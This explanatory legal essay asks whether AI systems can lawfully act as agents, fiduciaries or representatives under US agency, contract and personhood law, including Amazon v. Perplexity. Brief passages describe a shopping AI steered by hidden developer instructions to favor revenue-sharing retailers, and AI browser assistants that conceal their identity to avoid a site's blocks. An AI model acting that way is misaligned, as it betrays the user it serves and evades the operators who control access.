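# Can software lawfully act as an agent, fiduciary or representative under existing law?

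## Agents, fiduciaries, representatives and legal persons

Agency law governs one person acting for another. It determines, for instance, when a broker's signature commits a client and what the broker owes the client. The laws on trusts, guardianship, powers of attorney and appearance in court cover other ways of standing in for someone. Judges and legislators made nearly all of these rules for humans and companies, but AI systems now do some of the same work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) begins with OpenAI's January 2025 release of a system that could order groceries and book flights through a web browser, and lists negotiating health insurance plans among the possible consumer uses.

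Suppose Ruth, a woman in Delaware, gives one AI system four jobs. It buys her a laptop, moves her savings between investment funds, and speaks for her at a hearing when a builder sues her. Later, when a stroke leaves her unconscious, it chooses between surgery and drugs. Each job raises a different legal question. For the laptop, the question is whether the seller can hold Ruth to the price. For the savings, it is whether anybody owed her loyalty while the money was moving, and who that was. At the hearing, the judge has to decide, before listening to any argument, whether the system may appear for another person at all. The surgeon needs consent from somebody with the legal power to give it, and who has that power is largely a matter of statute. The answer for one job is therefore a poor guide to the next. Software may well be able to arrange an enforceable sale from start to finish and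 still have no power to make Ruth's medical decisions.

### Principal, agent and third party

The usual American starting point is the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a private association of lawyers, organizes and states judge-made rules. Many courts follow it, though none has to. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, trace the series back to 1933 and credit it with shaping much American writing on agency.

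Under the Restatement's definition, agency requires a principal who shows assent to someone else acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and an agent who consents to do so. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, counts informal and implied consent as enough, so nobody needs to sign a contract. Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that a relationship lacking any of these elements is not agency. One of her examples is *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 case in which the sponsors of a California ballot measure claimed to be agents of the state so that they could defend the measure on appeal. The Supreme Court rejected their claim, partly because they had no principal who could give them instructions.

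The third party in this example is the laptop seller. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the law has to protect sellers because, if principals could keep good bargains and disown bad ones, no seller could rely on an agent, and having one would be of little use. When an agent with authority makes clear whom they represent, the contract is between the seller and the principal, and the agent is not a party to it. When the agent hides the principal's existence, the seller can also hold the agent to the contract. If the agent is an AI system, the seller loses that fallback, because software has no money and nobody can sue it.

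Whether an agent's act legally binds the principal depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. This authority has to extend beyond literal instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m., wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had implied authority to do so, given the hurry and the lack of direction.

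Apparent authority, like actual authority, requires a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal's conduct, but the belief must be the third party's rather than the agent's (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). Suppose Ruth tells a shop that her nephew handles her purchases, but privately tells him to spend no more than $800. He orders a laptop for $1,200. Because the shop didn't know about the limit, Ruth owes it the full $1,200, and she can seek the extra $400 from her nephew. (In a similar example in Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit owes the $50 difference.) If Ruth had never spoken to the shop, her nephew's own assurances would not have been enough. The model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent.

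The test for actual authority is awkward to apply to an AI system because it is hard to say what software reasonably believes. Apparent authority seems more promising because it depends only on the seller's belief and Ruth's conduct. Mik (2026), reviewing DeMott's newest article in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reports that DeMott denies that AI systems are agents but thinks apparent authority could still help to impose liability on people who hold such a system out to others.

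The software industry uses "agent" in a different sense. In computer science, an agent is roughly anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, and Ruth's AI system easily qualifies. The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), calls "AI agent" a functional label and not an accurate legal description. Kolt quotes a similar complaint from 1897 by Lord Herschell, an English judge, that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent." Under the Restatement, what an industry calls a relationship does not control whether it is legally an agency.

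### Fiduciaries and other representatives

A fiduciary is a person who must put another's interests first within the scope of a role. Every agent is a fiduciary, so whether someone is an agent can decide whether a claim against them succeeds. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, which DeMott discusses, customers named a price for a hotel room without knowing which hotel they would get. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could obtain the room for less, and it kept the difference on top of its stated fee, without telling anyone. An agent who did that would have breached their duty. But the federal appeals court held in 2013 that Priceline was not its customers' agent, because a customer who had placed a bid had no control over how Priceline got the room or what it paid. Priceline therefore did not owe its customers an agent's duty of loyalty.

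The court's reasoning could apply in other cases. The court also observed that the deals went through almost instantly, so customers had no time to send new instructions. A company that runs an AI shopping service could make the same argument. So even if a legal person is behind the software, Ruth should not assume that this person is her agent.

Many fiduciaries are not agents. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal, who can change the instructions at any time, whereas some fiduciaries substitute for the person they serve and act on their own judgment of that person's interests. The standard example is a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit. If Ruth's nephew manages her savings as her agent and she tells him to sell a fund, he must sell it, but a trustee holding the same money could ordinarily refuse.

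"Representative" is the broadest of these terms. It covers anyone who acts in another's place, whatever the source of the power. An agent's power comes from the principal's consent, often given in a contract, and the principal can withdraw it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual principal's loss of capacity also ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A written instrument can provide otherwise, which is why people sign powers of attorney, documents that authorize someone to act in the signer's place, while they are still well.

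If Ruth signed nothing, the power has to come from somewhere else. Nebraska's legislation on medical decisions, in the text on Counsel Stack, names an "agent, guardian, or surrogate", and each gets power in a different way. The patient picks the agent, and a court appoints the guardian. A statute gives power to the surrogate, often a close relative, when the patient has chosen nobody. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also mentions agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances without the principal's consent.

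For software, it matters a great deal whether a person can create the role by her own agreement. Ruth can agree in advance to pay for whatever her AI system orders, and that agreement is the main legal basis for her obligation to pay. She cannot make the system her guardian this way, because she has no power to appoint one. A health-care agent is an intermediate case, because Ruth chooses the agent but a statute limits whom she may choose.

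### Persons and individuals

All of these definitions rely on the word "person." A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and owe duties. According to the glossary in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a legal person can sue and be sued, own property and make contracts. The Restatement's definition, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, includes individuals, governments, and any organization or other entity with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations. An entity gets that capacity from the law that created it. A Delaware corporation, for example, can be an agent because Delaware's corporate law allows it.

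Intelligence does not affect whether the law treats something as an agent or a tool. A dog has purposes and dislikes of its own, but it is still classed as an instrumentality, a tool whose effects the law attributes to the person using it. Powell thinks the law should change to recognize autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency, and so concedes that it does not do so now.

"Individual" is narrower than "person." In statutes it normally means a human being and not a company, so a bank can act as an agent but cannot fill a post that a legislature has reserved for an individual. The E-SIGN Act, the 2000 federal statute on electronic contracts and signatures, includes individuals, corporations, trusts, estates and partnerships in its definition of "person" (text on GovInfo). It lists software under "information," along with sounds and databases. The definition of "person" also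 varies between legal texts. According to Powell, the Restatement's definition leaves out ordinary trusts and estates.

### Two questions and three answers

Each of Ruth's jobs raises two questions, whether the AI system's act can bind her and whether the system itself can hold the role, with the duties that come with it. With a human agent, the two usually go together. The nephew holds the role, so his purchases commit Ruth. With software, answering the first question does not settle the second. Under the U.S. E-SIGN Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent (the statutory name for a program that acts without human review at the time) took part in making it, so long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A program's act can therefore bind Ruth, but the statute gives the program no office and no duties to her, so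 it does not answer the second question.

A user can still be liable if the answer to the second question is no. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that a California statute now bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

Existing law can treat either question in one of three ways. It permits the use of software when a legislature or court has accepted it, as Congress did with sales like that of Ruth's laptop. It forbids that use when a rule expressly excludes software, whatever the user wants. In agency law, a comment to the Restatement comes close to this by stating that a computer program cannot act as principal or agent, but the comment alone does not bind courts. Otherwise, the law does not address the question, usually because its drafters had no reason to think about software.

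A statute that doesn't mention software sometimes leaves room for its use. If a statute requires a landlord to give a tenant written notice and has no rule on how the landlord produces it, an AI system can presumably write and send the notice. But a statute that doesn't mention software may still exclude it by defining who can serve. Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, defines "agent" as "an individual appointed under a power of attorney for health care." Delaware Code's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2025) uses the same definition. A patient who names an AI system on her form has not named a qualified agent, unless a court were to extend "individual" beyond human beings, which would be surprising. Naming the company that sells the system wouldn't work either, since a company is not an individual. The definition leaves open whether a human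 health-care agent may consult an AI system before deciding.

These rules are mainly those of the United States, where most are state law. State courts develop the common law of agency, and state legislatures write the statutes on powers of attorney, guardians and medical decisions. Congress legislates in particular fields, such as electronic contracts across state lines. States differ, for example, on how much weight to give the parties' own description of their relationship. DeMott expects most courts to treat it only as evidence, but Minnesota's precedents focus on the will of the supposed principal and can give effect to a clause disclaiming agency.

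Statutes can vary even when they share a name. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model acts, approved its latest Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act in 2023 and recommended it to every state, according to a Hawaii Senate bill on the subject. The Commission can only recommend the text, and each legislature decides whether to enact it and what to change. Delaware's code, not the Commission's draft, therefore determines who may serve as Ruth's health-care agent.

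## Whether software can be an agent at common law

A Delaware patient cannot appoint an AI system as her health-care agent, because the statute requires the agent to be an individual. No statute generally defines an agent at common law, so the common-law argument has to start from section 1.01 of the Restatement. Its definition, which Kolt reproduces, requires assent, consent and control, and both parties have to be persons.

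According to Powell, the list of persons in section 1.04 ends with a catch-all for any other entity that can have rights and obligations. If a legislature gave rights and obligations to a new kind of entity, that entity could therefore be an agent without any change to the Restatement. No American legislature has done this for AI systems, and a few states have passed laws against it.

Comment e to section 1.04 rules out computer programs as agents and classes them, "at present," as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Under the same comment, if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool. The drafters had therefore considered unpredictable programs and still classed them as tools, though arguments for treating AI systems as agents often start from the systems' unpredictability.

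The Restatement's notes cite Joseph Sommer's article *Against Cyber-Law* (2000) in support of the comment. Sommer's reasons, as Powell summarizes them, are that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, cannot sue or be sued, and has no interests of its own. Combined with section 1.01, these reasons give an argument with four premises: an agent must be a person, consent to the role, be under the principal's control, and be able to answer for a breach. Software plainly does not meet the personhood requirement today. The other premises are still worth testing because they bear on whether granting software personhood would be enough to make it an agent.

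### Personhood

Powell objects that the comment describes obsolete machines. Following a Swedish research program, Powell distinguishes automated systems, which mostly need a structured setting, from autonomous ones, which can plan and act in unstructured settings and handle unforeseen events. On this view, Sommer and the drafters had only automated systems in mind, and the words "at present" allow a different answer now. Powell's examples, from 2020, are self-driving trucks and self-managing data centers. An AI system that can navigate an unfamiliar shop's website and buy something there is at least as good an example.

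Powell is right about the technology, but this doesn't help much with the law, because personhood under section 1.04 does not depend on autonomy. A newborn baby is a person though it can do almost nothing, and so is a corporation, which can act only through the people who run it. An AI system will not become able to own property or owe a debt by getting better at its tasks. As Mik says, legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision, not from computing power or passing the Turing test.

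Powell's fallback is to put the software in control of a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed creating a limited liability company that has no members and leaving an autonomous system in control of it. The company, rather than the software running it, could then be an agent. Powell concedes that the scheme depends on each state's company statute, which the legislature can amend.

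The scheme would also break with a very old pattern. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists the nonhuman legal persons of the past two thousand years, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom legal authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. A company with no members, run by a program, might have no such officeholder.

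Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that an agent need not be a legal person. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject, they point to Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but made contracts for their masters. A program could likewise have authority without having rights, and courts would hold the user to whatever it did within the authority the user had given it. They think this is fairer than treating the program as only a tool, which would bind the user to everything it does, including an absurd order that the seller could see was a mistake. Under the rules on authority, the seller could not enforce that order, because the seller could not have reasonably believed that the program had authority to place it.

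The Roman example shows that a legal system can separate the power to bind someone from legal personality, but not that the common law has done so. Roman magistrates had to create special lawsuits before a slave's creditor could recover from the master, and American courts have created nothing similar for software. They have had little need to, since contract law can already hold users to deals their programs make and has its own rules for obvious mistakes. Chopra and White's case is therefore much stronger as a proposal for reform than as an account of current law.

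### Consent and control

Agency law requires little to establish consent. If Ruth asks her nephew to buy her groceries and he sets off for the shop, he has agreed, whatever he was privately thinking. An AI system that replies "I'll take care of it" and opens the shop's website seems to have done about as much. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) offers a theory that would support this comparison. It argues that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state, and that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk.

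The comparison fails instead on the ability to refuse. The nephew's conduct counts as consent partly because he could have said no. AI systems do refuse some requests, but they follow their provider's training and instructions in doing so, so a refusal looks more like the provider's policy than the system's own decision to stay out of the relationship. *The Phantom Agent* treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attributes their conduct to identifiable human principals, which leaves the duties with the humans and does not require the software to consent.

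Control is the requirement that software meets most easily. Ruth can lower her system's budget, change its instructions halfway through or switch it off. But she also controls her car, and nobody thinks the car is her agent. Control distinguishes agents from trustees, and from companies like Priceline that deal with a customer on their own account, but it doesn't distinguish agents from tools.

Ruth's control may also be less complete than it looks. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping system favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. Ruth would then have written only one of the two sets of instructions the system follows. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law does not yet have adequate tools for dealing with hidden principals.

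### Answering for breach

Legal doctrine does not require an agent to have assets of its own. People with no money act as agents every day, and some legal systems accept agents who cannot be liable to their principals at all. Mik, in setting out DeMott's argument, concludes that an agent must have assets, because an agent who breaches a duty can owe the principal compensation.

India's Contract Act of 1872 is the clearest example of a law under which someone can act as an agent without being responsible to the principal. Section 182 defines an agent as a person employed to do any act for another, or to represent another in dealings with third persons. Under section 184, any person may become an agent as between the principal and third persons, but only an adult of sound mind can be responsible to the principal under the Act. So if a man has his fifteen-year-old niece sell his motorcycle and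 she carelessly accepts a bad price, the sale binds him and he has no claim against her under the Act. Similarly, under section 3.05 of the Restatement, any person can ordinarily receive power to affect another's legal relations, but the agent's own capacity determines what liabilities the agent takes on.

These rules separate the power to bind from the ability to pay, but both begin with "any person," so by their terms they do not extend to software. The fifteen-year-old can own property and owe other kinds of debts, and she will become an adult. A court can enter judgment against a bankrupt nephew, and Ruth may collect when he finds work. With an AI system, there is nobody to enter judgment against. The fourth premise therefore adds little to the first doctrinally, although it helps explain why the law requires a person.

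Software might have a slightly better chance of being recognized as an agent under Indian law than under American law. The General Clauses Act of 1897 says that "person" includes companies and associations or bodies of individuals, but does not limit the term to them. Indian courts have also long recognized Hindu idols as legal persons, which would give a judge a precedent for recognizing something that is neither human nor a company. The precedent fits software awkwardly, though, because an idol acts through a human manager.

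English law also defines agency as a relationship between persons and allows minors to be agents. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC*, a 2007 tax dispute over insurance software, the High Court took the view that only a person with a mind can be an agent. The judge cannot have meant this quite literally, because companies have no minds and English law has long accepted them as agents. On software, however, this view is as firm as the Restatement's comment, and it comes from a court.

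### Apparent authority without an agent

DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, returned to the subject in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik quotes DeMott's conclusion that an agentic AI system is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the agent of neither. How independently the system operates makes no legal difference. DeMott also warns against applying only the attractive parts of agency law to "AI agents" by analogy, because the terms get their meaning from the rest of the doctrine.

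DeMott would still use apparent authority. Section 2.03 of the Restatement covers "an agent or other actor," so the one who appears to have authority need not be an agent. Suppose a furniture store tells its customers that the assistant on its website can approve refunds. The store has set a private limit of $200, and the assistant approves $350. The customer could not have known about the limit or checked whether the software was working properly, but did have the store's own statement. DeMott would let courts use that statement as an "anchor" for the store's liability, without pretending that the assistant is a person.

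Mik has two doubts about applying apparent authority here. First, it may be unnecessary, because if the assistant is the store's tool, the store is already responsible for what it does. Second, apparent authority depends on the third party seeing two actors and believing that one speaks for the other. Mik doubts that someone dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon, and notes that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine fits even less well when the software runs unseen in the background or when two AI systems deal with each other.

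The point about perception seems right for a company's own website, but it is weaker when a system writes to a seller, "I am an AI assistant acting for Ruth." The seller then sees Ruth and the system as two actors, but would still have to point to something Ruth did, such as telling the seller to expect messages from the system.

Apparent authority is not always redundant, because it can make a different person responsible than the tool theory does. The tool theory assigns responsibility to the person who uses the tool, while apparent authority assigns it to the person who held the tool out to others. For example, a small hotel might tell guests to change their bookings through an assistant that a travel company owns and runs. If the assistant promises a free night, the travel company is the more obvious user, but the guest relied on what the hotel said.

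### What the user would be taken to know

A court could adopt apparent authority for software without adopting the rest of agency law. Full agent status would bring in the other rules, including imputed knowledge. Under that rule, a principal has notice of facts the agent knows if they are material to the agent's duties, which stops people from using an agent to stay ignorant. If Ruth's nephew reads in the listing that a laptop is refurbished and buys it for her without telling her, Ruth cannot later complain that the seller kept it from her.

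An AI system in the nephew's place may have opened forty product pages and several hundred reviews, and its model was trained on a large part of the web. According to Mik, imputation might extend to material information that was available to the system, that it processed or inferred, and perhaps even to what it could reasonably have inferred. Suppose one review reports that the battery overheats. If the battery later burns Ruth's desk, the seller could answer that she legally knew of the danger when she bought the machine, though she had never seen the review. The requirement that facts be material would exclude most of the training data, but not the report about the battery.

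Imputing the information a system finds to the principal who uses it would help people in disputes with the principal, because it is usually hard to prove what a principal knew. DeMott thinks that imputation could "simplify litigation" and make the opacity of AI systems matter less. For example, a lender that used a system to approve thousands of loans could not defend itself by saying that no employee had noticed what the system found in the files.

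Mik urges caution because the rule developed around knowledge in human brains. What a neural network "knows" is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is hard to extract. This seems a serious problem for what the model learned in training, but much less so for the page with the battery review, since a log of the pages the system opened would prove that it had read that one. If courts wanted some imputation without charging users with the contents of a neural network, they could impute only the contents of the logged pages. As long as the system counts as a tool, the imputation rule does not apply to its user, although a court may still ask what a careful buyer would have found out.

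### Agency law as a source of standards

Much recent scholarship uses agency law without claiming that software can be an agent. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the system may use, when it must report back or whether it may delegate some of the work. Agency law has dealt with such omissions for centuries through rules on authority, loyalty and delegation, and economists have studied the same problems in terms of relying on someone who knows more than you do. Kolt uses both fields to describe what can go wrong.

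Kolt is less confident about the traditional remedies. People control human agents by paying them well, watching them and suing them. These methods may not work on a system that makes decisions nobody can interpret and operates at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI systems more visible to those who govern them and to settle who is liable for them.

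Desai and Riedl go further in separating the law's aims from its methods. They read agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet," and look to software engineering for ways to meet it. They think applying agency law directly would be a mistake, partly because it would encourage people who say software is becoming conscious or generally intelligent.

One of their methods is the application programming interface, or API, the set of requests that a company's server will accept from other programs. If an airline's API allows nine seats per booking, an AI system that makes a mistake cannot book nine hundred at once, whereas a contract rule could only give the airline a claim afterwards. Another method is value alignment, training a system to act on people's intentions and norms. Riedl and Desai had earlier matched this with implied authority, since both deal with incomplete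 instructions. They also found that computer scientists had paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties, including what a system should disclose to them. In their newer article, they want alignment training to cover the fiduciary duties.

The argument about APIs assumes that the AI system will use one. Many systems instead operate an ordinary browser, clicking and scrolling as a customer would, and the shop may not know that software is doing it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over this arrangement.

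### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI system, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon.com, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. A browser can identify itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

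Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The dispute was over whether customers' permission was enough to let the Assistant into their accounts when Amazon had barred it. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon."

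According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures gathered people's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' agreement, caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The appeals court compared this to letting a friend log on to your email account, and held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. Under that precedent, a user's permission does not entitle a company to access a website that has refused it entry.

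The crucial question was therefore whether anyone besides the user was entering. At the June hearing, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested one possible view, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity goes in. Amazon supported this view by pointing to Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper." Perplexity replied that the Assistant was only software, with no intent apart from what the user told it to do. Perplexity was in effect arguing for the position in the Restatement's comment, which conflicts with how the industry likes to describe its products.

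On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The hacking statute punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and Judge Smith concluded in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that "whoever" means a person. However advanced the Assistant was, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one who accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's, and receiving screenshots from a customer's computer and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to access. The user had therefore accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The earlier court in *Power Ventures* had only assumed that the company accessed Facebook, and had focused its analysis on authorization.

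The judges were also careful because the statute is mainly a criminal one, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, and the court thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose shoppers to criminal liability.

In the court's view, only the user had entered, so it did not need to hold that her permission passed to her software. If the Assistant had been a legal person acting as the user's agent, it would have been a second visitor, and Amazon could have turned it away much as Facebook turned away Power Ventures. Classing the software as a tool probably gave the user more freedom here than classing it as an agent would have.

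The court interpreted two computer-crime statutes and did not apply the law of agency. It was judging only whether Amazon was likely to win. Smith wrote that the opinion created no new legal regime for such systems and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The court also left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry.

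Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By September 21 Amazon had filed an amended complaint in the trial court. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, the evidence may differ from what the August ruling was based on.

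Amazon has shifted its emphasis from hacking to contract. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms its users accept. Amazon has since blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and customers who send Muse to the store now see a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed." Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and compares it to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. If Amazon's reading of its terms is correct, Ruth could break her contract with the store by sending an AI system to buy the laptop, even though the August ruling treats her as the one who accessed the store.

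## What "person" and "individual" mean in statutes, and laws that exclude AI

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling depended on reading "whoever" in the hacking statute to mean a person. Similarly, a statute's wording often determines who may hold a role. Legislatures usually write either "person" or "individual," often without considering machines, and that choice can exclude software before a judge considers how well it works.

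In federal statutes, "person" and "whoever" include corporations, partnerships and several other bodies "as well as individuals," unless the context indicates otherwise (first section of the United States Code, quoted in Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). An individual is therefore one kind of person, presumably the human kind.

### "Individual"

The Supreme Court confirmed that reading in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The relatives of Azzam Rahim, an American citizen who died in the custody of Palestinian intelligence officers, sued the Palestinian Authority. The federal statute they sued under allows claims against "an individual" who commits torture under a foreign nation's authority. The Court held that the statute allows claims only against human beings. It reasoned that people do not ordinarily call an organization an individual, and that the statute also uses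 the word for the victim, who must be a human being. The Court added that Congress can give the word a wider meaning, but only if there is some indication that it intended to.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, argued for a wider meaning in patent law. He applied for two patents that named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, followed *Mohamad* and found no sign that Congress meant "individual" to cover anything other than human beings. The Act also uses "himself or herself" when it requires inventors to state that they believe they are the original inventor. The judges said the definition was enough, so they did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. They did not decide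 what happens when a human invents something with an AI system's help.

A statute can exclude software without using the word "individual." Thaler also lost a copyright case in 2025, when the D.C. Circuit held that an AI system is not an "author," a word the Copyright Act does not define. The UK Supreme Court rejected DABUS as an inventor in 2023 under a statute that defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Still, "individual" excludes software about as firmly as a legislature can without mentioning software. A Delaware judge would start from the same ordinary meaning of the word when reading the health-care statute that governs Ruth's surgery.

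### "Person" and "any other legal or commercial entity"

The meaning of "person" is harder to predict, because context can narrow it to exclude even companies. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), an association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees, under a statute that allowed this for any "person" too poor to pay. The Supreme Court held that only human beings qualified, partly because an association cannot be poor in the way a human can.

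More often, the definition is broad. The health-care acts require an agent to be an individual, but the Uniform Power of Attorney Act allows any "person," which includes corporations, trusts, partnerships, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity." Someone who wanted to appoint an AI system could try to rely on that last phrase. Courts try to give every word some effect, so "commercial" should cover something that "legal" does not, perhaps a business with no formal legal status. An AI system that buys, sells and controls a digital wallet is commercial in some sense, so one could argue that it qualifies.

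The main difficulty is the word "other," because courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. Everything on this list is either a human being or an organization that can already hold rights or owe duties under the law. "Commercial entity" still adds something to the list on this reading, because it can cover people who do business together without forming a company.

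PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that a federal court in California found that a decentralized autonomous organization, a group that makes its decisions through programs on a blockchain, could count as a general partnership. The court did not make the code a person, but its finding left the participants without limited liability, so they might have to pay themselves.

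The rest of a statute usually supports the same reading. An act on powers of attorney requires the agent to act loyally and keep records, and makes an agent who violates the act liable for the loss. If "person" included Ruth's AI system, these provisions would impose duties on something that could not pay for the loss if it broke them. The argument that "person" includes software therefore probably fails, though it is not absurd. A legislature that wants to be certain can exclude AI by name.

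### Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to bar AI from legal personhood. Its statute provides that AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood." Representative Tammy Nichols, the sponsor, had to rewrite the bill within days of its first hearing. Her original version excluded "animals," which include human beings, and did not exempt corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The final text preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022.

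The Idaho legislature placed the statute among the rules on parties to lawsuits, so its most direct effect is probably to stop anyone from suing in an AI system's name. It also applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law," so a broad definition of "person" elsewhere in Idaho's code would not override it. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman discusses, wants Idaho to repeal the ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of corporations that AI systems operate. That conflict looks avoidable, because a corporation is still a corporation when software makes its decisions, and the statute's final sentence protects it.

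Utah's 2024 law is more thorough. It forbids any governmental entity, defined to include the courts and the legislature, to grant AI legal personhood or to recognize that AI already has it. The ban also covers ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Unless a later legislature repeals the law, a Utah judge cannot develop the common law to recognize an AI system as a new kind of legal person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, challenged the statute in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide.

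Utah defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or any other person. Liebman asks whether the state's ban on personhood for nonhumans forbids giving a nonhuman any one of those rights, all of them, or enough of them to amount to personhood. The first reading would contradict Utah's own law, which already lets people set up trusts for their pets. The ban's scope matters for software because, as Chopra and White's comparison with Roman slaves suggests, a program could make contracts for someone else without being a legal person. A Utah statute that made a program's purchases binding on its user would give the program neither rights nor obligations, so the ban would not obviously prevent it.

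North Dakota's 2023 law began as a bill that would have prohibited the state from granting personhood to AI, animals, corporations or governmental entities. Lawmakers replaced the prohibition with a definition of "person," and North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) records votes of 85 to 5 in the House and 47 to 0 in the Senate. "Person" now means an individual, an organization or a government body, and it "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object." The same section of the code, in the text on Counsel Stack, defines "organization" to include "any legal or commercial entity," but nobody can use that catch-all to get around the exclusion of AI. These definitions do not apply, however, when the context requires something else or another statute has its own.

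Tennessee followed in April 2026 with Public Chapter 781. The bill as filed, Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), provides that "person" includes a corporation, firm, company or association. Because "includes" may not limit the definition to the things listed, it could be argued that others are covered too. The new law makes that argument much harder for software by excluding AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine." The bill would also have defined "life," "human being" and "natural person," but the Senate narrowed it to "person" on April 6, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The law took effect on April 23, according to Orrick's *Tennessee*.

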